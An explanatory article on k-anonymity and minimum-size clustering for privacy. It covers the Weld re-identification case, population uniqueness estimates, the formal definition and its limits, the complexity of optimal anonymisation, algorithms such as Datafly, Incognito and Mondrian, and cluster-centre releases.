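# k-Anonymity and Minimum-Size Clustering as Privacy Protection in Machine Learning

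## Linking attacks and the definition of k-anonymity

k-anonymity is a rule for releasing records about people without revealing which record belongs to whom. A table satisfies the rule when every record in it looks the same as at least k − 1 others on the attributes that an outsider could already know, such as age, sex and postcode. Minimum-size clustering carries the idea over to data that do not fall into neat categories: an algorithm sorts records or users into clusters of at least r members, and the data holder releases only facts about whole clusters. Statistical offices and universities have applied minimum sizes to the tables they publish, and technology companies apply them to advertising audiences and to summaries of what people ask AI assistants.

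Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney introduced k-anonymity in 1998, in *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information*. They meant it to defend against linking attacks, in which someone identifies people in a dataset without names by matching its records to those in a dataset with names.

### The Massachusetts case

In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission, the agency that buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, held medical data on about 135,000 employees and their relatives, with nearly a hundred attributes for each visit. Believing the data were anonymous, it gave one copy to researchers and sold another to industry, as Sweeney recounts in *k-Anonymity* (2002). The records had no names but included each patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code, along with diagnoses, procedures and medications.

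Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, paid twenty dollars for the voter registration list of the city of Cambridge. It gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of every registered voter. The insurance data also contained ZIP code, birth date and sex, so she could join the two files on those columns and match names to diagnoses. William Weld, the state's governor, lived in Cambridge and was in the insurance data. Six people on the voter list had his birth date. Three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his ZIP code.

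Most of the field's vocabulary can be explained with this attack. Names and addresses are explicit identifiers, which *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) defines as data that let anyone contact a person directly with no further information. Many people share a birth date, a sex or a ZIP code, but few or none share all three, so together these attributes form a quasi-identifier, a term Sweeney takes from a 1986 paper by the statistician Tore Dalenius. Under her formal definition, a set of attributes is a quasi-identifier if its values uniquely identify even one person in the population. The diagnosis is a sensitive attribute, which the outsider does not know and the release should not reveal about a named patient. The voter list is auxiliary information, as is anything else the attacker brings to the attack, including gossip and newspaper reports.

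The join works so often because there are far more possible combinations of sex, ZIP code and birth date than there are voters. For Cambridge, Sweeney counted two sexes, five ZIP codes and a hundred years of birthdays, which makes 365,000 possible combinations. The city had 54,805 voters, so most of them had a combination that no other voter shared.

In *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012), the epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones found the case weaker than its reputation. About 99,000 people lived in Cambridge at the time, and the voter list covered only 55% of them. An unregistered man could have shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code, and the matching hospital record could have been his. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code. If birthdays fall evenly over the year, the chance that none of the other 173 had Weld's birthday is (364/365)^173,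 or about 62%. With 150 men, it is 66%. By this estimate, the voter list alone gave Sweeney roughly a two-in-three chance of having the right man.

That estimate is probably too low. It counts all 174 men as possible alternative matches, although the registered ones could be ruled out using the list. By Barth-Jones's own figures, about 35% of Cambridge's adults were missing from the list. If the same share held for men of 50, about 61 alternatives remained and the chance of a correct match was about 85%, which is still short of the certainty that many retellings imply.

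Barth-Jones's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that news coverage made the voter list unnecessary. Weld had collapsed on stage at a college graduation on 18 May 1996. Television stations replayed the fall, and newspapers reported the hospital, the tests, the diagnosis of influenza and his discharge the next day. Anyone with the insurance data could have looked for a man admitted to that hospital on that date. The case is therefore poor evidence that a voter roll is enough to identify an ordinary patient. But it is good evidence that an attacker who already knows a person is in a dataset can use auxiliary information to find their row without a population register, as long as no other row resembles it.

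Linking to voter lists has identified people who were not famous. Members of Sweeney's research group matched public profiles from the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers share health and genetic data, to voter lists and other public records. According to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, 84–97% of the names they predicted were correct. The attack works much less well on coarser data. Under one standard in the US health privacy rules in force since 2003, data holders may publish only the year of birth and the first three digits of the ZIP code. Barth-Jones reports a 2011 government test in which a team of statisticians tried to match about 15,000 patient records, prepared to that standard, against an expensive commercial database. The hospital system checked the results and confirmed two matches.

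Attackers usually cannot perform that final check. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, distinguish a putative re-identification, where the quasi-identifiers agree, from a confirmed one, where someone has compared the result with the truth. They bought files of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates from four commercial vendors and compared them with the confidential census responses. Among the commercial records that fell within the census's blocks, only 37% agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age band. Incomplete registers, Barth-Jones's main complaint, are evidently still an obstacle for attackers who rely on bought data.

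### How many people are unique

Other people are as exposed as Weld if no one else shares their combination of values. In a famous 2000 working paper, Sweeney concluded from 1990 census summaries that 87% of the US population, 216 million of 248 million people, were likely to be unique on birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. The share was 53% when she used town instead of ZIP code, and 18% when she used county.

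A rough calculation in American Scientist (2014) makes a number of that size plausible. In a ZIP code with 5,000 residents of each sex, whose births are spread evenly over a hundred years (36,500 dates), the chance that none of the other 4,999 people of the same sex shares a given person's birth date is (1 − 1/36,500)^4,999, or 0.87. About 4,360 of the 5,000 would therefore have a unique birth date among residents of their sex. But real populations are concentrated in large age cohorts and populous ZIP codes, where shared birth dates are more common, so the true share should be lower.

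Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, estimated that the share of people who are unique by ZIP code, sex and date of birth is lower than Sweeney's 87%. For each group of n people of the same sex and age in a ZIP code, he assumed that birthdays are spread evenly over the year and calculated the expected number who share their birthday with no one else in the group as n × (364/365)^(n−1). Adding up these numbers across the country gave 61% of the population for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the difference from 87% because he lacked the details of Sweeney's method, but he suspected that coarse age tables in the 1990 data contributed to it.

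The counting rule in Sweeney's paper would explain much of the gap. She divided the residents of each ZIP code into eight age bands and counted the possible combinations of birth date and sex in each band. For ages 19 to 24, there are 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If a band held no more people than combinations, she counted everyone in it as likely to be unique. This overestimates uniqueness, because when 4,380 people are distributed at random over 4,380 combinations, only about 37% of them share theirs with no one. Golle's 61–63% is the safer figure to quote, and it is still a majority of the population.

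Within these averages, the share of people who are unique varies greatly with age. Weld's ZIP code had about a thousand men aged 20, many of them students, and Barth-Jones calculates that only 6% of them would have shared their birth date with no one else in that group. The share also depends on how detailed the data are. Golle found that replacing the full birth date with the year alone, while keeping sex and ZIP code, cuts the share of unique people from 63% to 0.2%. People who are not unique may still share their details with only a few others. On birth date, sex and county, 14.8% of the population were unique in 2000, but 43.6% were in groups of five or fewer.

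A more recent figure uses a coarser age and a much smaller area. In the 2010 census, 44% of people were unique on age in years, sex and census block, the smallest unit for which the Census Bureau publishes counts. Adding race and ethnicity raises this to 57%. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, trace the 44% figure to a court declaration by the Bureau's chief scientist, John Abowd. They also filled simulated blocks with people drawn at random from the national distribution of age and sex, and 47.7% of these people were unique on age and sex within their block. People can therefore be unique without being unusual, because each block has few people relative to the number of possible combinations of age and sex.

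### The definition

k-anonymity forbids lone rows, and small clumps of rows as well. Let T be the table that the data holder releases and Q its quasi-identifier. Write T[Q] for what remains of T after deleting every column outside Q, with duplicate rows kept. In Sweeney's formulation, T satisfies k-anonymity with respect to Q if and only if every combination of values that occurs in T[Q] occurs there at least k times. Put differently: sort the rows into groups that agree on every attribute in Q, and the smallest group must have at least k rows. (Most papers call such a group an equivalence class.)

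A table that is k-anonymous on a set of attributes Q is also k-anonymous on any smaller set of attributes from Q, because removing a column can merge groups but never split them. For example, a table that is k-anonymous on age, sex and postcode is also k-anonymous on age and sex. However, if an attacker knows one more column outside Q, that column can split every group into groups smaller than k.

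Sweeney had also considered a different condition, k-map, under which every released record must match at least k people in the outside population. A data holder can seldom check this, because it rarely knows what the population looks like in the files that attackers might use, but it can always count matching rows in its own table. Requiring k matches within the table is also stricter, because k different people who match there also match in the population. It also covers attackers who know that their target is in the data, which newspaper readers in Massachusetts could have guessed about Weld.

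An invented example shows the definition at work. A hospital wants to release six records. Its own file has the exact ages 22, 24, 27, 41, 45 and 48, so anyone who knows a patient's age can find the row. The hospital replaces each age by a ten-year band and publishes this:

| Group | Age | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20–29 | flu |
| A | 20–29 | asthma |
| A | 20–29 | diabetes |
| B | 40–49 | cancer |
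| B | 40–49 | cancer |
| B | 40–49 | cancer |

Age is the quasi-identifier here, and diagnosis is the sensitive attribute. The group column is a label for the reader and is not part of the release. Each age band occurs three times, so the table is 3-anonymous.

Suppose an attacker knows that Nora is 24 and was a patient. Three rows match her, and nothing in the release makes one more likely than the others, so the attacker can link her name to a particular row with probability 1/3. In a group of m rows the probability is 1/m, and every group in the table has at least k rows. The probability is lower still if the attacker is not sure that Nora was a patient. k-anonymity therefore guarantees only that someone who knows a person's quasi-identifier, and nothing else relevant, can link that person to a record with probability at most 1/k. Sweeney states this guarantee without probabilities, saying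 that linking the table to the outside sources on which the holder based Q cannot narrow a match to fewer than k individuals.

### What the guarantee assumes

Another abstract by Samarati and Sweeney from 1998, reproduced on the Data Privacy Lab's *De-identification Project* page, says that a recipient should be unable to associate the released information with a set of fewer than k people. The formal definition counts rows rather than people. The two agree only under certain conditions, and whether k-anonymity works in practice depends on whether those conditions hold.

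The data holder has to choose the right attributes for Q. Sweeney explicitly assumes that the holder can recognise which of its columns also appear in outside sources. She concedes that a wrong choice leaves people easier to identify and that no holder can know everything its recipients know, so contracts and policies have to address the remaining risk. The Weld case shows how demanding the assumption is. If the commission had coarsened birth dates and ZIP codes until the insurance data were 10-anonymous on birth date, sex and ZIP code, a newspaper reader could still have found the man admitted on 18 May with influenza, because the data also included visit date and diagnosis, which were outside Q. The identifying columns need not be demographic. Any unique combination that appears in both a nameless dataset and a named one can serve, as Sweeney told Health Data Management in *Data Re-Identification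 Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, and later attackers have used film ratings and location traces.

Each person must also have exactly one record. Sweeney assumes this for simplicity, but her leading example was a file organised by visit. A patient with three visits has three rows in such a file, all with the same birth date, sex and ZIP code. Those rows can form a group of three that contains no one else, so the table passes the test for k = 3 without protecting that patient. Counting distinct people instead of rows in each group fixes this, but the data holder must track which rows belong to the same person until the release is finished.

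The k-anonymity guarantee applies to each table considered alone. Sweeney constructed two 2-anonymous versions of the same twelve-patient file, one with less specific race and ZIP codes and the other with less specific birth years and sex. Anyone who joins the two versions on the medical problem can recover combinations of these attributes that each belong to only one patient.

Lastly, the attacker must learn nothing from how the holder produced the table, including the order of its rows. For example, if the hospital leaves its six rows in order of exact age, as they are above, then the flu belongs to the youngest patient in group A, and someone who knows all three patients can work out the rest. Sweeney advises shuffling the rows before release.

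### A property of the table

Row order is a small leak, but it reflects a general problem. k-anonymity constrains only the output table, not the procedure that produced it. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, notes that it is easy to contrive a procedure whose output is always k-anonymous and always reveals the original data in full.

In group A of the hospital's table, for example, the patient with asthma is 24, the one with diabetes is 27 and the one with flu is 22. A program could list these ages in alphabetical order of diagnosis, join the digits and add them after a decimal point to the upper end of the age band. It would then publish the age in all three rows as "20 to 29.242722". This band contains every true age, so it is a correct generalisation. All three rows have the same band, so the group still has three members and the table is still 3-anonymous. But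 anyone who knows how the band was made can read off the exact age for each diagnosis, and if they also know that Nora is 24, they learn that she has asthma.

No hospital would write such a program, but the example shows that inspecting a table cannot establish that its release was safe, because what the table reveals may depend on the procedure that produced it. Ordinary anonymisation software does not hide digits in its output, but it does choose its bands by looking at the data, and an attacker can reason backwards from that choice. Differential privacy, the main rival approach, avoids this problem by placing its requirement on the algorithm rather than on the table.

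### Re-identification and attribute disclosure

The bound of 1/k concerns re-identification, the act of attaching a name to a record. Most people are more afraid of attribute disclosure, in which someone learns their diagnosis. Preventing re-identification does not necessarily prevent attribute disclosure, although in the Massachusetts case re-identification would lead to it, since anyone who found the governor's row could read what was in it.

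Group B shows that k-anonymity can fail to protect a person's diagnosis. An attacker who knows that Carl is 45 and was a patient cannot tell which of three rows is his, but all three list cancer, so the attacker learns his diagnosis with certainty even though the table is 3-anonymous. The attacker is as unsure of Nora's diagnosis as of her row, but only because her group, group A, happens to contain three different illnesses. The definition does not require this variety because k-anonymity sets no condition on the sensitive column.

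An attacker can also re-identify a record without learning anything new about the attribute used to find it. Anyone who found Weld's row through the newspaper reports already knew about the influenza. Such an attacker learns everything else in the row, which may be a great deal in a file with nearly a hundred attributes per visit.

### Choosing k

Data holders mostly pick a k between 3 and 10. Cohen calls 5 a common choice and traces how EdX, the online course platform founded by Harvard and MIT, chose it for a dataset about its students. Guidance from the US Department of Education says that statisticians regard a cell size of 3 as the absolute minimum and that larger minimums, "e.g., 5 or 10", may reduce the risk further. EdX settled on k = 5 based on that wording.

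The reason for starting at 3 is that in a group of two, each member knows which row is their own and can therefore read the other's. In a group of k, a member who rules out their own row has a 1/(k − 1) chance of picking another member's row correctly, so k = 3 is the smallest value at which a fellow patient still has to guess. Above that, the choice of k is a judgement about what chance is acceptable. An outsider's chance of picking the right row is at most 33% at k = 3, 20% at k = 5 and 10% at k = 10. Further increases in k reduce this bound by less, and going from 10 to 20 lowers it by only another five percentage points.

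Larger groups make the data less detailed, because the data holder has to widen age bands, merge districts or drop rows to form them. Barth-Jones warns that such changes can distort the relationships between variables that medical researchers want to study, often without the researchers noticing. Neither the definition of k-anonymity nor any theorem about it determines how large the groups should be.

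Minimum-size thresholds are older than k-anonymity and come from the practice of publishing counts. According to the *Declaration of John M. Abowd* (2021), the Census Bureau withheld 1970 census tables that covered fewer than five households, and it broke characteristics down by race only where each reported category had at least five people. The Bureau had dropped this method by 1990 because users disliked the gaps in the tables and it had concluded that its thresholds did not fully protect people against re-identification.

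## Making a table k-anonymous by generalising and suppressing values

After choosing k and the quasi-identifier, a data holder faces the optimisation problem of making its original table k-anonymous while deleting or blurring as little as possible. Blanking out every cell of the quasi-identifier would achieve k-anonymity, but the result would be nearly worthless to researchers.

### Measuring what is lost

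Meyerson and Williams (2004), in *On the Complexity of Optimal K-Anonymity*, studied the simplest version, in which the holder either leaves a cell alone or replaces it with a star. The cost of a release is the number of stars. They give the example of a hospital's list of people who had an X-ray, with all four columns in the quasi-identifier:

| Surname | First name | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
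| Stone | Beatrice | African American | 47 |
| Stone | Harry | African American | 34 |
| Ramos | John | Hispanic | 22 |
| Reyser | John | Caucasian | 36 |

For k = 2, the solution that suppresses the fewest cells pairs the two Stones, who share a surname and a race, and the two Johns, who share only a first name. Each Stone loses two cells and each John loses three, so ten of the sixteen cells become stars. If the holder may also generalise values, the Stones' ages can become 30–50, the Johns' ages 20–40 and the Johns' surnames R*, which leaves only four cells fully suppressed.

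The permitted broader values usually form a hierarchy with exact values at the bottom and a star at the top. Sweeney (2002), in *Achieving k-Anonymity Privacy Protection Using Generalization and Suppression*, builds one for ZIP codes by replacing digits with stars from the right, so that 02138 becomes 0213\*, then 021\*\*, then a full row of stars. She measures each cell's loss of precision as the fraction of the hierarchy's steps applied to it, so 021\*\* has a loss of two thirds. The precision of a table is 1 minus the average loss over its cells.

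In *k-Anonymization with Minimal Loss of Information*, Gionis and Tassa consider such measures of information loss arbitrary. Suppose ages run from 1 to 120 and the hierarchy has a single middle level of ten-year bands. Replacing 27 with 21–30 moves up one of two levels, so the loss is one half. Another common measure counts the values that remain possible and gives a loss of (10 − 1)/(120 − 1), or about 8%, for the same change. Gionis and Tassa prefer entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain the hidden value is. By this measure, hiding someone's sex loses at most one bit, while hiding one of 1,024 equally common ZIP codes loses ten.

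The table that loses the least information by any of these measures may still be the wrong one for its readers. Gionis and Tassa concede that if a disease is related to sex but not to place, researchers would rather lose the ZIP code than the sex, however many bits of information the ZIP code holds.

### Why the minimum is hard to find

Meyerson and Williams proved that minimising the number of stars is NP-hard for every k of 3 or more. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in the size of the input, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

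Their proof disguises a known hard problem as a table. For k = 3, take a set of people and a list of permitted teams of three. Is there a choice of teams from the list that puts every person in exactly one team? (This is the perfect matching problem for hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points.) Build a table with a row for each person and a column for each team. Write 0 if the person belongs to the team, and otherwise the person's own number. With six people and the permitted teams {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {1, 4, 5}, the table is:

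| Person | Team {1, 2, 3} | Team {4, 5, 6} | Team {1, 4, 5} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Two rows can agree in a column only where both have a 0, so three rows can agree in a column only if they are the three members of that column's team. They cannot agree in two columns, because no two teams have the same members. In any 3-anonymous version, each row therefore keeps at most one cell. With n people and m teams, the release needs at least n(m − 1) stars, which is 12 here. It has exactly that many only if every row keeps one zero, and then the groups of identical rows are permitted teams that include each person exactly once. In the example, people 1 to 3 keep the first column and people 4 to 6 keep the second. An algorithm that always found the minimum number of stars would therefore also solve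 the team problem.

Tables like this one, with a column for every team and a new value for every person, look nothing like hospital data, but later proofs avoided most of these unusual features. Aggarwal, Feder and colleagues (2005) proved the problem hard with only three different values per column. *The k-anonymity Problem is Hard* (2007) showed that even getting arbitrarily close to the minimum is hard for yes-or-no data with k = 3, and for tables of eight columns with k = 4. Chakaravarthy, Pandit and Sabharwal (2010), in *On the Complexity of the k-Anonymization Problem*, reduced the number of columns to three, though the columns in their proof can hold arbitrarily many values. They also showed that, unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of 6238/6237 of the minimum, which rules out only algorithms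 that are almost perfect.

The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of columns and the number of values per column are both fixed, but this is little help in practice. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Data Privacy Problems* (Blocki and Williams, 2010) gives an algorithm for ℓ columns with c possible values each. Its running time includes a term of 2 raised to a power of order k²(2c)^ℓ. For k = 5 and three columns of ten values, k²(2c)^ℓ is 200,000.

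The same paper shows that the minimum can be found in polynomial time when k = 2. An optimal solution needs only pairs and triples, because any larger group can be split without adding stars. Blocki and Williams count the stars that every possible pair and triple would need, then look for the selection that covers each row once with the fewest stars. Choosing triples is hard in general, as the team problem shows, but here adding a third row to a pair never reduces the number of stars per row. A triple therefore always needs at least half as many stars as its three pairs combined, and under that condition an existing matching algorithm finds the best selection. The result also holds for generalisation hierarchies, but Blocki and Williams warn that the algorithm would be complicated to implement. The case k = 2 is also the least useful, since a group of two gives its members no protection from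 each other.

### An algorithm with a guarantee

For larger k, one can settle for a solution that is provably not too far from the best. Meyerson and Williams's algorithm groups similar rows and then, within each group, stars out the columns where the rows differ.

No group needs more than 2k − 1 rows. A group of 2k or more can split into two groups of at least k, and since each half has fewer rows to reconcile, the split never adds a star. The algorithm therefore considers only groups of k to 2k − 1 rows. It rates each by its diameter, the largest number of columns in which any two of its rows differ, and tries to make the sum of the diameters small. It has three steps:

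1. List every possible group of k to 2k − 1 rows. Repeatedly pick the group with the smallest diameter per row not yet covered, until every row is in at least one group.
2. Repair the overlaps. If a row is in two groups and one of them has more than k rows, remove the row from the larger group. If both have exactly k rows, merge them. The merged group has at most 2k − 1 rows, because the two shared at least one.
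3. In each group, replace with stars every column on which its rows disagree.

The greedy choice in step 1 gives a cover whose sum of diameters is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible. To show this, we divide the diameter of each chosen group equally among the rows it newly covers. Consider a group in the best possible cover, with diameter d. While j of its rows are still uncovered, the algorithm could pick that group and add only d/j of diameter per new row, so the next of its rows to be covered gets a share of at most d/j. The shares of all its rows add up to at most d(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is less than d(1 + ln 2k). The repairs in step 2 never increase the sum of the diameters, because removing a row cannot widen a group, and the union of two groups that share a row is no wider than the sum of their diameters.

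In a group of diameter d, stars replace at least d cells in every row, so a group of at least k rows needs at least kd stars. Meyerson and Williams show that it needs at most 3k²d. The ratio of these two limits is 3k. Multiplying it by the greedy factor, 1 + ln 2k, shows that the algorithm uses at most 3k(1 + ln 2k) times the minimum number of stars.

For k = 5 this is 15 × (1 + ln 10) = 15 × 3.30, or about 50 times the minimum. If the best solution stars out just over 2% of the cells, an algorithm could delete the entire table and still meet the guarantee. The bound is loose and can be tightened. If a group of s rows disagrees on a column, at least s − 1 of its s(s − 1)/2 pairs differ there. No pair differs in more than d columns, so the group disagrees on at most sd/2 columns and needs at most s²d/2 stars. Since s is at most 2k − 1, the guarantee for k = 5 improves to about 27 times the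 minimum, which is still weak.

Running time is a worse obstacle, because step 1 has to examine every possible group of nine rows, and a table of 1,000 rows has about 2.7 × 10²¹ of them. Meyerson and Williams offer a faster version that considers only balls, each consisting of all the rows within some distance of a chosen row. They state its guarantee as 6k(1 + ln m), where m is the number of columns. But a ball can contain all n rows of the table, so Gionis and Tassa describe the guarantee as growing with k ln n.

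### Better guarantees

Aggarwal and colleagues reduced the factor to the order of k with a fast algorithm. It links rows into trees, always joining a row to one of its k − 1 nearest neighbours, until every tree has at least k rows. In an optimal solution, each row shares a group with at least k − 1 others, so it has at least as many stars as there are cells in which it differs from its (k − 1)th nearest neighbour. The total length of the links therefore cannot exceed the minimum number of stars. The algorithm then cuts large trees into pieces. According to Gionis and Tassa, no piece has more than 2k − 1 or 3k − 5 rows, whichever is larger, and the number of stars is at most that many times the minimum. For k = 5 the factor is 10. *Approximation Algorithms for k-Anonymity*, by Aggarwal and colleagues, achieves lower factors for small k, with 1.5 for k = 2 and 2 for k = 3.

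They also showed that no algorithm can guarantee a factor better than the order of k if it uses only the distances between pairs of rows. For example, if k rows each have a 1 in their own column and 0 everywhere else, any two rows differ in just two columns, but making all k rows identical requires suppressing all k columns.

Gionis and Tassa overcame this limit by having the greedy algorithm weight each group by the information each row loses when the whole group becomes identical, instead of by the group's diameter. A group's total loss is then exactly its weight times its number of rows. Since groups have between k and 2k − 1 rows, the conversion now contributes a factor of less than 2, compared with 3k for Meyerson and Williams. The approximation guarantee becomes 2(1 + ln 2k), or 6.6 for k = 5, and it also covers generalisation hierarchies. However, the algorithm still has to list all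 the candidate groups.

Kenig and Tassa (2017), in *A Practical Approximation Algorithm for Optimal k-Anonymity*, made the approach usable while keeping an approximation guarantee of order ln k. Their algorithm searches for generalised records that fit at least k rows, such as "woman, 30–39, any postcode", instead of listing every group. On three datasets, including a census extract of 45,222 people, it lost less information than Aggarwal and colleagues' method and the leading heuristics, which have no guarantee. It was usually slower, and its running time rose steeply with the number of columns. Kenig and Tassa think the wait is worthwhile because organisations often spend months or years collecting the data. That argument is reasonable for a single release of a modest table, but weaker for a company that publishes every day.

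### Coarsening whole columns

Most practical tools consider only some of the possible solutions, which makes the problem smaller. In full-domain generalisation, every value in a column moves to the same level of its hierarchy, so if one ZIP code loses its last digit, all of them do. Analysts like the result because the categories are consistent. This restriction also leaves few tables to compare, since a column whose hierarchy has h steps has only h + 1 possible levels.

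Sweeney's Datafly, from 1997, checks only some of the generalisations in even this small space. It counts how often each combination of quasi-identifier values occurs. While more than k rows have combinations that occur fewer than k times, it generalises the column with the most distinct values. It then deletes the remaining rows with rare combinations. In Sweeney's example of twelve patients and k = 2, the birth dates are all different, so Datafly reduces them to years. Ten patients then form matching pairs, and Datafly deletes the rows of the two who match no one.

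The resulting table has a precision of 0.75. Sweeney reports 0.90 for a version that generalises individual cells and keeps all twelve patients. Recalculating from her hierarchies gives about 0.82 for that version, so Datafly's table is less precise, but by a smaller margin than she states.

*Incognito* (LeFevre, DeWitt and Ramakrishnan, 2005) introduced an algorithm of the same name that finds every k-anonymous full-domain generalisation of a table, so the data holder can choose among them by any measure of quality. A k-anonymous table remains so when any column becomes coarser, and a table that fails on some of its columns also fails on all of them together. To save work, Incognito therefore tests single columns first, then pairs, then triples and so on, and discards any combination that contains a known failure. On nine columns of the same census data, the hierarchies allow 12,960 combinations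 of levels. For k = 2, an exhaustive bottom-up search tested 12,818 of them, while Incognito needed 4,307 tests in all. In the worst case, its work still grows exponentially with the number of columns.

### Mondrian

Generalising a whole column in the same way can remove detail from a crowded part of the data because of a few unusual rows elsewhere. The Mondrian algorithm, from LeFevre, DeWitt and Ramakrishnan's *Mondrian Multidimensional K-Anonymity*, instead adapts the bands to each region of the data. It treats each row as a point in space, with one axis for each column of the quasi-identifier. It picks a column, usually the one whose values are most spread out relative to their original range, and splits the rows at the median. It then repeats this on each half, and stops dividing a group when every possible cut would leave fewer than k rows on one side.

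Their example has six patients and k = 2. Four are men aged 25, 26, 27 and 28, with ZIP codes 53711, 53711, 53710 and 53711. Two are women aged 25 and 27, both in 53712. The first cut separates ZIP codes up to 53711 from 53712, so the four men are on one side and the two women on the other. The women are already a group of two. The men split again at the median age:

| Rows | Age | Sex | ZIP code |
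|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25–26 | Male | 53711 |
| 2 | 27–28 | Male | 53710–53711 |
| 2 | 25–27 | Female | 53712 |

If every age cut had to apply to the whole table, the second cut would be impossible, because it would also separate the two women. All six patients would then have the age band 25–28. Mondrian's bands are narrower, but they overlap: a 25-year-old appears under 25–26 or 25–27 depending on the ZIP code, so a researcher can no longer count patients by a single set of age bands. (Some clustering methods publish a group's centre instead of such ranges.)

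Mondrian's running time grows only slightly faster than the number of rows. Finding the best set of cuts is again NP-hard, but LeFevre and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the groups that greedy cuts produce. When no further cut is possible, a group has at most 2d(k − 1) + m rows, where d is the number of columns and m is the largest number of identical rows. With three columns, k = 5 and no duplicate rows, the limit is 25. When cuts must apply to the whole table, the largest group can grow in proportion to the table. In their experiments, Mondrian often produced better tables than exhaustive searches over whole-column cuts. However, *A Framework for Efficient Data Anonymization* (2009) gives an example with k = 4 in which Mondrian stops after a single split, leaving groups so coarse that it loses much more information than necessary.

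### What current software optimises

ARX, an open-source program that began at the Technical University of Munich, is among the best-known current tools. The user supplies a hierarchy for each column, a value of k, a limit on how many rows the program may suppress and a measure of information loss. ARX then searches the full-domain generalisations, much as Incognito does, and returns the one with the lowest loss. When there are too many to search exhaustively, it uses heuristics and may miss the best one.

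"Optimal" in ARX thus means optimal among tables that treat each column uniformly, under the user's hierarchies and loss measure. A cell-by-cell solution could keep more detail. ARX can recover some of it by running again on the suppressed rows and generalising them to different levels, but this does not guarantee the smallest possible loss. Liang and Samavi formulate k-anonymity as an integer program in which researchers can give more weight to the columns they need. Exact solutions are again too slow for large tables, so they propose two faster algorithms that give close to optimal results.

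An optimiser cannot correct a badly chosen quasi-identifier, and with many columns even the best k-anonymous table may be too imprecise to use. The choice of groups can also leak information. The software also needs checking. Sweeney tested μ-Argus, a program from Statistics Netherlands, on her twelve patients. It was supposed to produce a 2-anonymous table, but it examined only some combinations of two or three columns and left one patient with a unique row.

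## Clustering records into groups of a minimum size

A generalised value such as 20–29 has to cover every age in its group, and a column goes blank for the whole group if a single row disagrees. Feder, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2010), in *Achieving anonymity via clustering*, proposed to drop this requirement. The data holder defines a distance between quasi-identifiers, sorts nearby records into clusters of at least r, and publishes the centre of each cluster instead of the records. (Later papers usually cite this work under the name of its first author, Gagan Aggarwal. Most of the team had also worked on the tree-building algorithm for k-anonymity.)

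### Publishing centres

For the six hospital patients aged 22, 24, 27, 41, 45 and 48, a release with r = 3 could look like this:

| Centre (age) | Patients | Radius | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 | 3 | asthma, diabetes, flu |
| 45 | 3 | 4 | cancer, cancer, cancer |

The radius is the largest distance between the centre and a member of the cluster. The first row shows that three patients are aged between 21 and 27, a narrower range than the ten-year band in the k-anonymous table. The diagnoses are listed alphabetically, so their order does not reveal which patient has which diagnosis.

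When records have several attributes, the data holder has to decide how to combine them into one distance, for instance whether a difference of ten years in age counts as much as ten kilometres. For categories, the simplest distance is the number of columns in which two records differ. The choice of distance determines which records are grouped together, and it is a matter of judgement, like the choice of a loss measure for tables. The algorithms below require only that the distance satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going through a third point is never shorter than going directly.

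A centre can distort the data much less than suppression does. Take five people and four attributes, all in the quasi-identifier:

| Town | Sex | Marital status | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| York | woman | married | teacher |
| Leeds | man | married | teacher |
| Leeds | woman | single | teacher |
| Leeds | woman | married | nurse |
| Leeds | woman | married | clerk |

For k = 5, all five rows must form one group. No column has the same value in all five rows, so suppression deletes all 20 cells. A cluster centre can instead take the most common value in each column: Leeds, woman, married, teacher. Each person differs from this centre in one cell, so only 5 of the 20 cells are wrong.

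The comparison makes clustering look slightly better than it is. Readers can see from a star that a value was suppressed, but they can't tell which values clustering has made wrong. A researcher who counts married people from the centre gets five instead of four, and knows only that each record may be wrong in one attribute. Generalisation could also keep some detail that suppression loses, for example by replacing both towns with Yorkshire. Still, Feder and colleagues are right that choosing centres freely often lets the holder release more information for the same group size.

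### What protection remains

Members of a cluster can have different quasi-identifiers, but they look the same in the release. *Smooth Anonymity for Sparse Graphs* (2022) applies a similar method to networks, publishing identical data for all users assigned to the same centre. If the hospital replaced the quasi-identifiers in each row with the values of its cluster's centre, every combination of values would occur at least r times and the table would be k-anonymous with k = r, but the published values would no longer be true of everyone in the group.

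The privacy claim is therefore the same as for k-anonymity, with r in place of k and under the same assumptions. An attacker who knows which cluster a patient is in can pick that patient's entry from the cluster's list with probability at most 1/r. Clustering still doesn't hide that Carl has cancer, because everyone in his cluster has it.

Centres and radii can also reveal details that a band would hide. If readers know that every centre is a real record, they can learn from the first row that one patient is exactly 24. A radius of exactly 4 around 45 means that some patient is 41 or 49. The holder can avoid both leaks by using centres that are not records and rounding the radii up.

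Attributes that the distance ignores pose a further risk. Suppose a cluster holds nine women and one man, and its list of diagnoses includes prostate cancer. A reader could infer that the man has it. *Privacy preserving clustering with constraints* (Rösner and Schmidt, 2018) proposes a stricter rule that requires every cluster to have a minimum number of members from each category, such as each sex.

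### The r-gather problem

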